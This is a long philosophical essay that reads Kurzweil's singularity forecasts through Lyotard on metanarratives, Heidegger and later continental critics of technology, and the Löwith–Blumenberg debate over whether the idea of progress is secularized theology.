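Lyotard thinks the two stories have been replaced by performativity, by which he means justifying knowledge by the best ratio of output to input. Readers have misunderstood the term because in the philosophy of language a performative utterance brings about what it states, as when a rector opens a university by declaring it open. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Lyotard's term as the power of language to effect action, but he defines it as efficiency.

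Lyotard explains the change by the cost of evidence. The human senses are limited, so scientists need instruments, and instruments cost money. Whoever has the most money can therefore prove the most. During the industrial revolution, owners discovered that better techniques also bring in profits, and that part of the profits can pay for research into still better techniques. The people who fund research then no longer need to justify it by appealing to humanity or spirit. They pay for scientists and instruments, he writes, "not to find truth, but to augment power." Students and governments likewise stop asking whether something is true and ask what use it is.

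Efficiency does not determine what the output is for. An engineer can program a machine to maximize its performance, but can't use the machine's calculations to decide whether that is the right goal. Lyotard insists that efficiency has no bearing on what is true or just, and he also fears its effects. Research loses its funding if no one can show that it contributes to performance, and he describes the pressure to be measurable or disappear as a form of terror. Shalizi thinks Lyotard equivocates, sometimes treating efficiency as the new justification for science and sometimes writing as if people now have to find their justifications in their own conversations.

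### Kurzweil: a grand story or a balance sheet?

Kurzweil's six epochs look like the German story, with intelligence in place of spirit, and with physics, biology and engineering as stages of its development. Historians of these ideas count Hegel among Kurzweil's intellectual ancestors. His account also contains some of the emancipation story, since he expects people to determine their own fate.

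Yet Kurzweil's favorite evidence is the number of calculations per second that a thousand dollars will buy. This is a ratio of output to input, which is nearly what Lyotard meant by performativity. The investment loop that Kurzweil credits with speeding up computing also closely resembles the one Lyotard described in 1979. On this reading, Kurzweil doesn't need a grand story and is instead an enthusiast for the performativity that replaced such stories.

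The texts support the grand-story reading better, because Lyotard's question is about justification. Kurzweil uses price-performance to explain why investors pay for research and to predict how fast machines will improve, but he relies on claims about purpose to explain why a universe full of intelligence would be good. When he moves from a rising curve to a cosmic purpose, he also makes the move that Lyotard questions in his example of the door, from "The door is closed" to "Open the door."

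Kurzweil's story doesn't fit Lyotard's definition perfectly, because a metanarrative has to justify institutions and Kurzweil describes his convictions as a personal philosophy. His books can't show whether companies use these convictions to justify themselves; that would take evidence from the companies' public statements. The historian Zoltán Boldizsár Simon also denies that the singularity is a story of progress at all.

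If the reading is right, it is also a problem for Lyotard, because a grand story that found readers in 2005 counts against his claim that such stories had lost their credibility. Ashley Woodward's *The End of Time* (2012) defends the claim by comparing it with Nietzsche's announcement that God is dead. Nietzsche expected God's shadow to linger long afterward, and grand stories may linger too. That could be so, but it makes Lyotard's claim hard to test, since both belief and disbelief in grand stories would then fit it.

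### Thought without a body

By the late 1980s Lyotard was writing directly about machine intelligence. "Can Thought Go On without a Body?", the opening essay of his *The Inhuman* (1991), is a dialogue between two speakers called only He and She.

Lyotard begins with the death of the sun, which he expects in 4.5 billion years. Woodward corrects the astronomy, noting that the figure is closer to five billion and that the sun is too small to explode, as Lyotard says it will, but will swell into a red giant and burn the Earth. Philosophers can think about ordinary death because someone is left to do so, but nobody will be left after the sun dies. Lyotard calls the sun's death the only serious question facing humanity, and claims that research in every field from dietetics to particle physics already serves to answer it, whatever its immediate aim. He treats thought as software and the body as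 its hardware, so the task is to build hardware that can keep thought running without the Earth.

He then raises a difficulty from Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher known for criticizing artificial intelligence. Computers apply binary logic to separate pieces of data, whereas people think more the way they see, by picking out what matters against a background they never take in completely. A machine that thought as people do would therefore need to be modeled on a body.

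She agrees, but adds further requirements. In her view, thinking means holding back ready-made answers long enough for something new to arrive. This hurts, because people are comfortable with what they have already thought. A machine at ease with its memory would have no reason to start thinking. "We need machines that suffer from the burden of their memory," she says. She adds that sexual difference leaves every mind with a sense of something missing, and that the resulting desire prompts thought. An intelligence built to outlive the sun would need to have that desire too.

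His half of the dialogue is badly dated. He concedes that the programs of the day have a "pathetic" record beside even an untrained brain, and Dreyfus's objection applied to machines that follow explicit logical rules. Current language models learn from examples and cope well with ambiguity. Her half doesn't depend on how well machines perform, so better programs don't refute it. But she gives little reason to believe that thought can start only from suffering, and even less that it needs sexual difference. An engineer could build a system that looks for gaps in its information without feeling anything. She would presumably deny that this is thinking, and the dispute would then be about what "thinking" means.

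### A fable told by "the system"

Lyotard returned to the dying sun in "A Postmodern Fable" (1993), which retells the history of life as a struggle over energy. Energy tends to disperse (entropy), but in some places, against the odds, it gathers into organized systems that last by drawing on energy from outside (negentropy). Lyotard treats living cells, sexual reproduction, human beings, language, farming, industry and liberal democracy as stages in the growth of such systems. By the end, only the death of the sun still threatens the process, and all research has become preparation for leaving Earth.

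Lyotard's story closely resembles Kurzweil's epochs and appeared a dozen years before the 2005 book. But Lyotard calls it a fable, and he ends by asking readers to reflect on it rather than believe it. Woodward draws on Lyotard's remarks to give five reasons why it isn't a metanarrative. It concerns only matter and energy. Its time is a succession of physical events, with no lost beginning for the future to restore. It has no goal of emancipation. It gives people nothing to hope for, since whatever leaves the Earth may be neither human nor alive. And it has no hero in the usual sense, because that role belongs to negentropy, a tendency rather than a subject that could be freed. Lyotard had already written in *The Inhuman* that development "needs no finality." It has a limit, the lifespan of the sun, but no goal.

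By most of these tests, Kurzweil's version is a metanarrative. He promises people longer lives, counts the machines as part of human civilization, and predicts that the universe will wake up. He describes much the same sequence of events as Lyotard but restores the hope and the hero that Lyotard leaves out.

Lyotard left them out to show what kind of justification remains. An earlier version of the fable opens with "The system said." The system is his name for an economy and a technology organized around growth. If the efficient use of energy is the only standard, the system may discard whatever performs badly, and Lyotard suggests that this could include the whole Third World. Woodward calls the fable a "post-metanarrative," the form the dream of emancipation takes once people have stopped believing in the older versions. He thinks Lyotard made the enemy's story as strong as he could to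 find out what could resist it. Lyotard's own answer is a debt to childhood. People begin life helpless and unformed, something of that condition survives their education, and art and thought draw on it. This gives little guidance for politics, and Lyotard asks what politics can still be, apart from resistance.

### Ansell Pearson and later readers

The philosopher Keith Ansell Pearson took the fable as Lyotard's own view. In *Viroid Life* (1997) he complained that Lyotard gave capital "a vitalism and a teleology," and so told the kind of grand narrative he had earlier declared dead. Woodward replies that Lyotard presents the story as the system's preferred account of itself, so he can hardly be repeating it unawares. Woodward's reading is more convincing, though he admits that Lyotard's irony partly caused the misreading.

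Ansell Pearson's case against transhumanism doesn't depend on that dispute. Following Nietzsche, he argues that people who find a drive toward complexity in nature are projecting their own wish for purpose onto it. He calls the new grand narratives "as anthropomorphic as hell." He also sees the hope of becoming pure information as an example of what Nietzsche called the ascetic ideal, a set of values that belittles bodily life in favor of a better world elsewhere.

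He adds several scientific objections. Natural selection doesn't favor complexity as such, and in some environments simple organisms survive much better than complex ones. If the asteroid thought to have killed off the dinosaurs had missed, human beings would probably never have evolved in their present form. The chemist Ilya Prigogine found that entropy can help organized systems form, so a story that treats entropy and organization as simply opposed is wrong about the physics.

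These points count against Kurzweil's claim that evolution moves "inexorably" toward greater intelligence, but less so against his argument about computers, which depends on what buyers choose.

Woodward admires the scientific objections but doubts that they will settle much, because a transhumanist can update the science. He gives the example of Charles Jencks, a theorist of postmodern architecture, who openly proposed the history of the universe as a new metanarrative for a global civilization. Jencks called it "spiritual" and wrote that the initial conditions of the universe contained laws of justice and harmony. It is hard to think of a discovery that would force him to withdraw this claim. Woodward prefers Lyotard's approach of asking what values such a story supports and whether the people telling it would accept the consequences. This is a better way to argue about purpose, but judging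 whether the predicted machines will arrive still requires the science.

Ray Brassier, another philosopher, uses the fable to reject consolation. He argues that escaping the sun's death would only delay the end, because the universe will run down until matter can no longer form. He concludes that thought is one perishable thing among others, and that philosophers should stop trying to restore meaning to existence. Kurzweil's sixth epoch would face the same end. His remark that the fate of the universe is "a decision yet to be made" assumes that intelligence could prevent it.

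A more recent article, *Lyotard's Brain and/or the Mathematical Universe*, deliberately returns to a literal reading of the fable. It draws on the engineer James Lovelock's account of "electronic life" as the successor to human beings, and on the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that the universe is a mathematical structure. The philosopher Yuk Hui, who builds on Lyotard, holds that something in the soul escapes calculation. The article raises the possibility that it escapes only calculation that people can follow. Language models, for example, process words in high-dimensional spaces that nobody can picture. On Tegmark's view, thinking might even be a fixed shape in the mathematical structure rather than a process that happens over time.

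The point about dimensions is weak, because the difficulty of picturing a space is no evidence that it contains whatever Lyotard meant by childhood or suffering. And even if Tegmark is right that the future is already fixed, it may not be the future Kurzweil predicts.

### Is the end of grand stories another grand story?

The best-known objection to Lyotard is that he refutes himself, since his account of the decline of all grand stories seems to be a grand story itself. Partway through the book, he asks whether he is obliged to tell a narrative of Western knowledge himself. He can reply that a metanarrative, by his definition, has to justify something, while a history of how such stories lost credit need not. In a later essay in *The Inhuman*, he went further and gave up the idea of a postmodern age that comes after the modern one. He wrote that dividing history into periods is itself a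 modern obsession, and that the postmodern is already present within the modern.

These replies clear him of contradiction, but they don't supply the missing evidence that most people no longer believe in grand stories. Supporting that claim would take surveys or something like them.

Another objection concerns Lyotard's competence in science. He later admitted that his knowledge of the science he had written about was "less than limited," that he had made stories up and cited books he had not read, and that he considered the book the worst he had written. In the book, for example, he concludes from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem that every formal system has internal limitations. The theorem applies only to consistent systems that contain enough arithmetic and whose axioms a mechanical procedure can list, and some simpler systems are complete.

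If Lyotard misunderstood the sciences, his claim that scientific progress produced the loss of faith in grand stories is weaker. But the gap between "is" and "ought" doesn't depend on Gödel, and neither does the observation that funders ask for results. Critics of Kurzweil can use both without trusting Lyotard on mathematics.

A defender of Kurzweil can reply more simply that calling something a story doesn't make it false. Lyotard has to agree, because by his own account nobody can judge a narrative by the rules of science, or science by the rules of narrative. "A machine will reach human-level intelligence by 2029" is a description, and people will check it in the ordinary way. Lyotard made a forecast of this kind himself when he wrote that, barring economic stagnation or a recession, it was hard to see what direction technology could take other than the computerization of society. He was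 right, and calling his forecast a familiar tale about progress would not have refuted it. He can still fairly object when someone treats a correct forecast as proof that the outcome deserves support.

The philosopher Max More avoids that step by holding that people can work for progress without any guarantee that it will come. He founded extropianism, a branch of transhumanism named after extropy, the opposite of entropy. One of his principles is "practical optimism," which he sets against both blind faith and pessimism. This purpose belongs to the people who pursue it, so Ansell Pearson's complaint about reading purposes into nature applies only where an extropian claims that the universe shares the goal. Lyotard could still ask who chose the goal and what happens to those who don't want it, but he could ask that of any political program. But without a law of progress, More's optimism gives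 him no grounds for naming a date such as 2045.

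## Heidegger's critique of technology and the continental philosophers who reject it

Max More treats technology as a means to ends that people have chosen. Martin Heidegger accepted this description as correct, but he thought that believing technology is neutral does more than anything else to keep people from seeing its nature. In his 1953 lecture "The Question Concerning Technology," he argued that modern technology is primarily a way of seeing things, and that it limits the ends people can choose. Later writers have used his ideas to criticize the hope of uploading minds and turning matter into computers. Continental philosophers disagree sharply about his ideas, though. Several welcome artificial minds, and one, Nick Land, sees a purpose in technological history that does not include people.

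### Seeing the world as stock

Heidegger begins by contrasting a windmill, which turns when the wind blows and stores none of its energy, with a mining company, which sees land as a coal deposit and digs up the coal so that its energy will be ready whenever someone wants it. He draws a similar contrast on the Rhine, where an old wooden bridge joined the banks and left the river as it was, but the engineers of a hydroelectric plant treat the river as a supplier of water pressure. To the objection that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, he answers that it is one only as a sight for tour groups sent by the vacation industry.

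Heidegger's word for this way of seeing is *Gestell*, which translators usually render as "enframing." Whatever people see in this way becomes *Bestand*, or stock, and counts only as something available for further use.

Heidegger argues that technology shapes people's purposes before they choose a tool, so it is not neutral. His example is a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather did but works for the timber industry, whether he knows it or not. Paper mills need cellulose, publishers need paper, and newspapers supply a public opinion that is itself available on demand. Nobody in this chain decided that a forest is a store of cellulose, but they all make their choices with that already assumed.

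People can become stock too, and Heidegger took the phrase "human resources" as a sign that this was happening. He thought the danger was greatest when people felt most in command, because someone who thinks of himself as lord of the earth is unlikely to notice that he has become stock himself.

Heidegger's theory is so general that it barely distinguishes one technology from another. In a 1949 lecture, he said that mechanized agriculture was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in the death camps. The comparison is repellent, all the more so from a man who had joined the Nazi Party in 1933. It also shows that the theory is of little help in deciding which machines to allow.

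Heidegger also came close to sharing Kurzweil's view that the course of technology is inevitable, a similarity his admirers tend not to mention. In a 1955 speech he said that no group of statesmen, scientists or business leaders could brake or direct the course of history in the atomic age. Unlike Kurzweil, he did not welcome this.

### Uploaded minds and computing stars

Kurzweil's sixth epoch closely fits the definition of enframing, because every star becomes a reserve of computing capacity. Uploading treats a person similarly. An engineer would scan a brain in enough detail to run its pattern on a computer, and could then store, copy and improve that pattern like any other file.

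Kurzweil could reply that an uploaded person is the user of the computer and not one of its resources. He values consciousness, and he wants uploading so that people can go on living. Iain Thomson (2025), in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, explains why this would not reassure a Heideggerian. On his reading, modern philosophy passed through two stages. In the first, philosophers from Descartes to Kant separated a conscious subject from a world of objects, which the subject tries to master. In the second, people turned the techniques of mastery on themselves. Heidegger first recognized this in Nazi eugenics, which treated human beings as material for breeding. At that stage the same person is both user and resource, so calling an uploaded person the user does not answer the objection.

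Heidegger traced the later stage to Nietzsche, whom he read as teaching that everything is force striving against force, with no goal except to keep striving. Thomson thinks most people now take something like this for granted without having read Nietzsche. It leaves them with one standard, getting the most for the least, which he calls the optimization imperative.

This is a useful diagnosis of Kurzweil, because the purpose of the universe's calculations is missing from his arithmetic. Someone who already accepts the optimization imperative would hardly see this as a gap, because more capacity would seem better in itself. Kurzweil does name other values, such as beauty and love, but a reader can reasonably ask what would happen to them if they conflicted with efficiency.

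The greatest danger, according to Heidegger, is that enframing could become permanent. He thinks people are distinctive because they can bring out meanings in things that nobody had seen before, as Michelangelo did with the marble that became David. Thomson describes a "double forgetting," in which people lose this ability and also any sense that something is missing. He adds that genetic engineering could make the loss literal and heritable, even by accident.

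It is hard to see what evidence could count against this. If uploaded people reported that their lives were rich and full of discovery, a follower of Heidegger could take the report as a symptom. The danger may still be real, since people sometimes adapt to bad conditions until they stop noticing them. But anyone who claims that it has happened needs evidence of the loss other than people's contentment.

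Thomson also argues that the singularity is not inevitable. He writes that its inevitability follows only if human consciousness is merely a product of the number and speed of connections in the brain, a premise he thinks is false. But a war or a treaty could stop anyone from building a machine with enough connections, so the singularity would not be inevitable even if the premise were true. And if the premise is false, an unconscious machine might still outperform people at every task, which is all that Good's intelligence explosion requires. The objection is stronger against uploading, because a person who wants to survive as software needs the software to be conscious.

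Thomson does not oppose machines. Heidegger hoped for a "free relation" to technology, in which people use devices without adopting the outlook that came with them. Thomson's everyday examples are telescopes that let people see something they would have missed and synthesizers that let composers make a new kind of music. He includes language models when people use them to clarify and criticize their own ideas. He applies the same thought to students who cheat with AI. A student who sees a degree as a way to get the best-paid job for the least work is being rational when he cheats, so Thomson thinks schools have to change what students believe education is for. By this standard, even a brain implant might be acceptable if a person used it to discover things rather than to raise a score.

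### Ashamed to have been born

Günther Anders studied under Heidegger. In March 1942, while in exile in California, he visited an exhibition of new machines with a friend, who lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back, as though embarrassed by how clumsy they were compared with the machines. Anders named the feeling "Promethean shame." In *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956), he explained it as shame at having been born instead of made. Unlike a product, which has a specification and replaceable parts, a human body comes about through an unplanned process and wears out.

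Babette Babich, in an essay for the Hannah Arendt Center at Bard College, applies this to Kurzweil. She argues that people who want to merge with machines want to be products, with serial numbers and interchangeable parts. Anders had already noted that engineers regarded the human being as a "defective design." In her reading, he foresaw Kurzweil's vision, including what she calls its "technological rapture," but took a darker view of it. She also points out that Kurzweil sells technology for a living, and compares the old body after an upgrade to an old iPhone in a drawer.

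Kurzweil's vocabulary supports Babich. In the 2005 book he calls the present body version 1.0 and describes versions 2.0 and 3.0. But he much more often gives a simpler motive, that he does not want people to die. A patient can want a new heart valve without being ashamed of having been born. Even if Babich is right about his motives, that would not show that the upgrade is impossible or bad.

Anders has a better argument that does not depend on anyone's feelings. When he spoke at a conference about the power of devices, someone objected that people are free to switch them off or not buy them. Anders replied that a single device may be a means, but all of them together make up a world, and "world is something otherwise than means." A man who refuses to own a telephone still lives among people who make their arrangements by telephone. In Kurzweil's future, people could likewise decline the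 implants, but they would live in a society run by and for those who had accepted them, and they could not choose the old world instead.

Anders adds that in such a world "What can be done counts now as what ought to be done." Babich traces this idea to Heidegger, who saw the same maxim in fascist, Soviet and American science. The maxim is too sweeping as a description of how laboratories behave, since scientists and governments sometimes hold back. But Anders does identify the step from "is" to "ought" that Lyotard also questioned.

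### Dupuy and the engineers who want surprises

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy takes up Anders's idea but thinks Heidegger misunderstood the technology of his own time. Heidegger regarded cybernetics, the postwar science of control and feedback, as the high point of the human drive for mastery. In *Cybernetics Is An Antihumanism*, an essay for Metanexus, Dupuy argues that the cyberneticians told people they had always been machines, rather than trying to make machines human, and so also undermined the proud conscious subject whom Heidegger took to be in charge.

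Dupuy's main target is a program that the US National Science Foundation promoted in a 2002 report. The program aimed to combine nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science to improve human performance. Since much of that technology did not yet exist, Dupuy examines the assumptions behind it. He borrows Karl Popper's idea of a metaphysical research program, a set of untestable beliefs about the world that guide what scientists try to do.

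Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005), in *Living with Uncertainty*, trace one of these beliefs, about control, to a lecture that John von Neumann gave in 1948. Von Neumann considered a network of artificial neurons that recognizes visual similarities in general. He conjectured that the simplest way to describe what such a network does might be to describe the network itself. If so, beyond a certain level of complexity, engineers can find out what a machine will do only by building it. He expected them to end up as helpless before their own creations as people are before complex natural phenomena.

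Dupuy thinks that engineers have since come to want this loss of control. He quotes Kevin Kelly's remark that "the power of a technology is proportional to its inherent out-of-controlness." Engineers who hope to create something like life must also hope for surprises, because living things produce novelty. The sorcerer's apprentice loses control of the broom by mistake, but Dupuy and Grinbaum write that people will now lose control of their creations "by design."

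Language models support von Neumann's conjecture fairly well, since nobody can state what a large neural network does more briefly than by listing its billions of numerical settings. Thomson mentions that GPT learned to write computer code without explicit training in it, and that its programmers built it to produce such surprises. But wanting a surprising answer is different from wanting an uncontrollable machine. A chess program can find moves that astonish its author, who can still switch it off, and making the program more capable would not change that. Dupuy's argument depends on cases in which the surprise and the loss of control cannot be separated, such as a self-replicating organism.

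Dupuy also worries about the difference between what people make and what they find already there. Arendt described human life as a mixture of the two, and in 1958 she predicted a rebellion against human existence "as it has been given." Dupuy sees this rebellion in the way enthusiasts describe nature. The futurist Damien Broderick calls the earliest living things "genetic algorithms," a term for a kind of computer program. Once people think of nature as a program, they will naturally ask whether a human designer could write a better one.

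Dupuy illustrates the confusion with a medieval Jewish story. The prophet Jeremiah makes an artificial man, who immediately asks Jeremiah whether he realizes what he has done. The man says that from now on, nobody who meets a stranger in the street will know whether God or Jeremiah made him. Jeremiah follows the man's advice to take him apart, and concludes that people should seek the knowledge needed to make a man but not use it.

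Dupuy's objection concerns self-government, not a religious ban on playing God, and he notes that both Jewish and Christian writers describe human beings as partners in creation. He argues that a free society has to set its own limits, and that new powers give it more decisions to make. Yet the people who acquire these powers also describe the mind that would make those decisions as a mechanism, which someone else could adjust. Dupuy asks in whose name they would adjust it. He concludes that moral resources shrink as power grows, and he calls himself a profound pessimist.

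### Brassier asks why the given should stay

Ray Brassier, who used Lyotard's fable to argue against consolation, answered Dupuy in 2014 in *Prometheanism and its Critics*. He warns that abandoning the future means giving up "the intellectual project of Enlightenment." He defines Prometheanism as the view that there is no reason to assume a fixed limit to what people can achieve or how far they can transform themselves.

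Brassier accepts that everyone starts from conditions they did not make. Dupuy goes further and writes of a fragile balance between the given and the made that people ought to respect. Brassier asks who determined the right proportions. If God made the world according to a plan, the plan could settle the question. But Dupuy does not appeal to a plan, and without one the given is whatever people have not yet changed, and depending on it is no reason to leave it alone.

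Dupuy, who once worked with the social critic Ivan Illich, holds that illness and death help give life its meaning, and that people who treat them purely as problems to solve lose the ability to make sense of them. Brassier replies that people can find meaning in pain they cannot avoid without needing pain for a meaningful life. If they did need some pain, Dupuy would have to say how much. For most of history parents expected to lose children in infancy, and hardly anyone now thinks parents lost something valuable when medicine began to prevent those deaths.

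Brassier wins this exchange, because a critic who wants to protect some part of the human condition has to say what is good about it, not just that nobody made it. Dupuy's question about who does the adjusting is harder to dismiss. Brassier answers that reasoning consists in following rules that people can also revise, and that explaining how the brain does this would not make the rules less binding. A calculator obeys the laws of physics and still gets sums right or wrong. Dupuy could respond that the calculator is right or wrong only for the people who use it. Brassier's answer also doesn't address Dupuy's warning about control, because people may have good reason not to start a process they cannot stop, even if nothing in the world as it is is sacred.

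The media theorist Alexander Galloway objects on political grounds. Brassier's essay belongs to a debate about accelerationism, roughly the view that the way out of the present order is to speed up its technological development instead of resisting it. In *Brometheanism*, Galloway likes the demand that the left take science and technology seriously, but he calls accelerationism paternalistic and says it is what "dot-com entrepreneurs want to see from the left." This doesn't refute Brassier's argument, which doesn't depend on whether entrepreneurs like it. But it does raise a question about his "we," because he writes as if humanity would remake itself, when in practice a few people would remake everyone else.

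### Land: the purpose belongs to capital

Nick Land taught philosophy at Warwick in the 1990s and later became a leading writer of the anti-democratic right. Sequence Press's contents list for the anthology *#Accelerate* includes his essay "Teleoplexy" (2014) alongside Brassier's. Most critics discussed so far think it a mistake to see a purpose in technological history, but Land thinks it has one that is not human.

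Land's argument starts from feedback. A thermostat corrects deviations, so the temperature stays steady. In other systems the output strengthens the process that produced it, so the process accelerates. Land thinks capitalism is one of these systems. Firms build machines to make goods, then reinvest the profits in better machines, and those that reinvest most effectively outgrow the rest. A process that began as a means to human ends comes to favor whatever makes it grow. Land calls this kind of purpose, which emerges from the circuit without anyone intending it, "teleoplexy". He expects the process to become intelligent in its own right, and he treats machine intelligence and the growth of capital as the same development.

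Kurzweil describes a similar loop between spending on computers and their improvement. But he counts the resulting intelligence as part of human civilization, and Land sees no reason why it should be. In a 1990s essay, Land described capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to assemble itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity.

A feedback loop is weak evidence of purpose. A forest fire spreads faster by drying out the trees ahead of it, but it doesn't aim to burn the forest. Land can answer that investors adapt when something blocks them, whereas a fire just goes out. That makes markets look more goal-directed, but the goals still belong to the investors, who might stop investing. Even if Land is right about purpose, it doesn't follow that the process is inevitable, since such a loop stops when it runs out of fuel or customers. Land is useful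 mainly as a test for Kurzweil. They describe the same mechanism but disagree completely about who benefits, so the mechanism alone cannot support Kurzweil's optimism.

### Negarestani: intelligence is not an amount

O'Sullivan notes in *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis* that the Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani, like Brassier, took inspiration from Land. Negarestani later defended artificial minds on quite different grounds. In *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), he asks what something must be able to do to have a mind, and takes his answer from Hegel and the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars.

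One can train a parrot to say "red" whenever it sees something red. A child who says "red" also knows that a red thing is colored and is not green, and that someone may ask her how she can tell. For Negarestani, thinking means holding oneself to rules of this kind, and a creature learns them only among others who ask for reasons and correct mistakes. He takes Hegel's "spirit" to mean this shared practice of reasoning, with nothing supernatural about it. The practice doesn't require neurons, so a machine could take part in it. Much of the book is a thought experiment in which an artificial creature first acquires a sense of space and time and eventually a language.

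The same argument leads Negarestani to reject the usual picture of superintelligence. Kurzweil treats intelligence as something that grows with computing power, and so speaks of it expanding a millionfold. On Negarestani's view, this is like saying that a judge with a million times more memory would be a million times more just. Mind improves when thinkers revise their concepts and standards, and past gains in hardware performance don't show that they will do so. He also objects that forecasters who extend present trends picture the future mind as an enlarged version of one present ability.

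That exposes a confusion in talk of a millionfold increase, but it is less reassuring about powerful machines. A system could design weapons or win every scientific prize without holding itself answerable to anyone, and its lack of spirit in Hegel's sense would hardly matter to the people who lost out to it. Language models are a harder case because they can give reasons and revise an answer under criticism. Negarestani can reasonably ask whether they are committed to the reasons they give, but his criterion doesn't come with an agreed test for answering that question.

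### Žižek on a mind without secrets

Slavoj Žižek, a Slovenian philosopher who combines the ideas of Hegel and the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, considers the merger from the perspective of the person undergoing it. His *Hegel in a Wired Brain* (2020) responds partly to Elon Musk's company Neuralink, which develops implants that connect brains to computers. Musk had suggested that people might exchange thoughts directly, without having to put them into words. Žižek asks what would remain of the self if people could do this.

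Žižek argues that people become subjects through the gap between what they think and what they say. Because others cannot see into my mind, I can lie, keep a promise that I regret making, or be polite to someone I dislike. I also find out what I think by trying to say it and failing. Žižek therefore holds that the clumsiness of language helps to produce thought, whereas Musk regards it as an obstacle between a finished thought and its listener. On Žižek's view, removing that clumsiness would not set a hidden self free. He similarly argues that the unconscious shows itself only in slips and distortions of speech, so it isn't a store of sentences that a scanner could read.

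Žižek therefore sees two possible outcomes. If the merger succeeded completely, nobody would be left to enjoy it. If it succeeded only in part, people would keep some inner distance from the network, but whoever ran it would learn a great deal about them. He finds partial success more likely and worries about it as a form of political control.

The argument applies best to minds that share everything. Kurzweil mostly expects each person's brain to be extended privately into computers elsewhere, and a person with such an extension could presumably still lie. Even a direct link between brains might not close the gap, because each brain develops its own patterns of activity. A device that carried a thought from one person to another would have to translate it, and translation introduces errors. People would still misunderstand one another, and Žižek's subject would remain intact.

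### Hui: more than one technology

Yuk Hui thinks that Heidegger and Kurzweil both mistakenly write as if technology were a single thing with a single history. In *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), he sets two claims against each other: technology is universal, because all peoples make tools that extend the body and preserve memory, and it is not universal, because what people make, and what they think they are doing when they make it, depends on their view of the cosmos and of how to live in it. He calls this combination of technical activity with a moral and cosmic order "cosmotechnics," and holds that there have been many.

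Hui's best-known example comes from the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese classic. A butcher tells his lord that his knife has stayed sharp for nineteen years because he lets it pass through the spaces between the joints of the ox. The lord says this has taught him how to live. Hui reads the story as showing that skill means using a tool in keeping with the way things are, or *dao*, and that this is when the tool is at its best. A Greek philosopher would have asked about the form that the craftsman imposes on his material. Hui argues that China's defeats in the Opium Wars led its reformers to import Western machines, believing that Chinese thought could govern them, but that a Western view of the world came with the machines.

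Hui's argument challenges any claim that all societies follow one path of technological development, with some simply further ahead. If Hui is right, technologies converged through conquest, trade and imitation, and people could in principle develop technologies that diverge again. He doesn't recommend returning to old Chinese methods, and he warns against nationalists who would like to use his argument to support such a return.

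Hui draws mostly on philosophical texts, which show what educated people thought about tools more clearly than what anyone built. A chip works the same way in Shenzhen as in California. Kurzweil could also cite Hui's own account of the nineteenth century, in which China adopted foreign machines when it could not defend itself without them. States' fear of each other drove this convergence. Hui can reply that such fear depends on political conditions, which can change. Whether states could agree to want different things is then a question for historians and political scientists as much as for philosophers.

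Neither Hui's historical case nor the other arguments indicate when a machine will reach human-level intelligence. Thomson does make a forecast. He asked ChatGPT-4 for a joke about philosophy, found the result painful, and concluded that comedy writers had little to fear for the foreseeable future. He also wrote that superintelligent machines were "nowhere in the offing." Later models have made his evidence obsolete, and Heidegger's philosophy could not have helped him predict how long it would last. Estimating when human-level or superintelligent machines will arrive, or how likely they are, requires measuring how fast AI is improving. Thomson's point that Kurzweil treats more computation as good in itself does not depend on this forecast, because it concerns what people should want.

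## Historical arguments that the story descends from theology

If more computation is not obviously good in itself, where did people get the confidence that history is heading toward something good? One old answer is that they got it from Christianity and forgot its source. Critics who apply this answer to Kurzweil are joining a dispute that two German philosophers began long before his first forecast.

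### Löwith: hope without God

In *Meaning in History* (1949), Karl Löwith, a student of Heidegger, examined the eighteenth- and nineteenth-century philosophers who wrote about history as a whole, among them Condorcet, Hegel, Marx and Comte. They thought history followed a logic of progress, so that even a dark age prepared the next advance. Löwith asked where this belief came from, since the Greeks and Romans mostly had not held it. They pictured cities and peoples growing, maturing and declining like plants, and took the repeating motions of the sky as their model of order. Jews and Christians taught that God had created the world once, that its history ran in one direction, and that it would end in a final fulfillment. Löwith thought the belief in progress could only have come from this teaching, even among writers who detested the church.

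The secularization thesis holds that modern ideas of progress are Christian ideas of salvation in worldly form. Löwith meant it as a criticism. He wrote that the modern mind sees "with one eye of faith and the other of reason," and therefore sees less clearly than Greek or biblical thinkers did.

The thesis claims both that people got the idea of progress from Christianity and that the idea makes no sense without God. The second claim is logical, so it doesn't depend on who influenced whom. Christians have a reason to expect a good ending, because an all-powerful God has promised one, while secular believers in progress expect one without that promise. Kurzweil has the law of accelerating returns in place of the promise, but even if that law held forever, it would guarantee more computing but not a good ending.

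### Blumenberg: an old question, a new answer

Hans Blumenberg replied to Löwith at length in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1983; first published in German in 1966). "Secularization" had long been a legal term for the seizure of church property, and Blumenberg thought that philosophers who used it were still making an accusation by treating progress as stolen property. Anyone who makes that accusation has to identify the property, show that the church owned it first, and show that modern thinkers took it.

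Blumenberg argued that the idea of progress doesn't match the Christian belief it supposedly came from. Christians expected God to break into history from outside, whereas believers in progress expect improvement to grow out of what people are already doing. For most of the Christian era, people also looked toward the Last Judgment with more fear than hope, and that fear gave them no reason to build for the future. Blumenberg traced the idea of progress instead to the seventeenth century, when scientists stopped treating Aristotle as the final authority and began to see knowledge as something that many people would add to over generations, using a shared method. Writers and artists similarly stopped treating ancient works as the permanent standard of perfection. By Voltaire's time, philosophers had extended the idea of progress to technology, society and everything else.

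Löwith could reply that better astronomy is not a theory of where humanity is going. Blumenberg explained how one was stretched into the other through "reoccupation" (*Umbesetzung*), which Fernández (2021), in *Blumenberg, Worldmaking, and Belatedness*, defines as finding new solutions to questions carried over from an earlier age. Christianity had taught people to ask what history as a whole is for, and had answered with a story that ran from the creation to the Last Judgment. When that answer lost its authority, people kept asking the question and expected modern philosophers to answer it. The philosophers used the idea of progress, which had never been meant for that purpose, and so turned a modest claim, that astronomers could do better than their teachers, into a law of all history. Haji Naseri and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Secularization Problem*, report that Blumenberg called the underlying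 problem "residual," a leftover from theology that the modern age would eventually lose.

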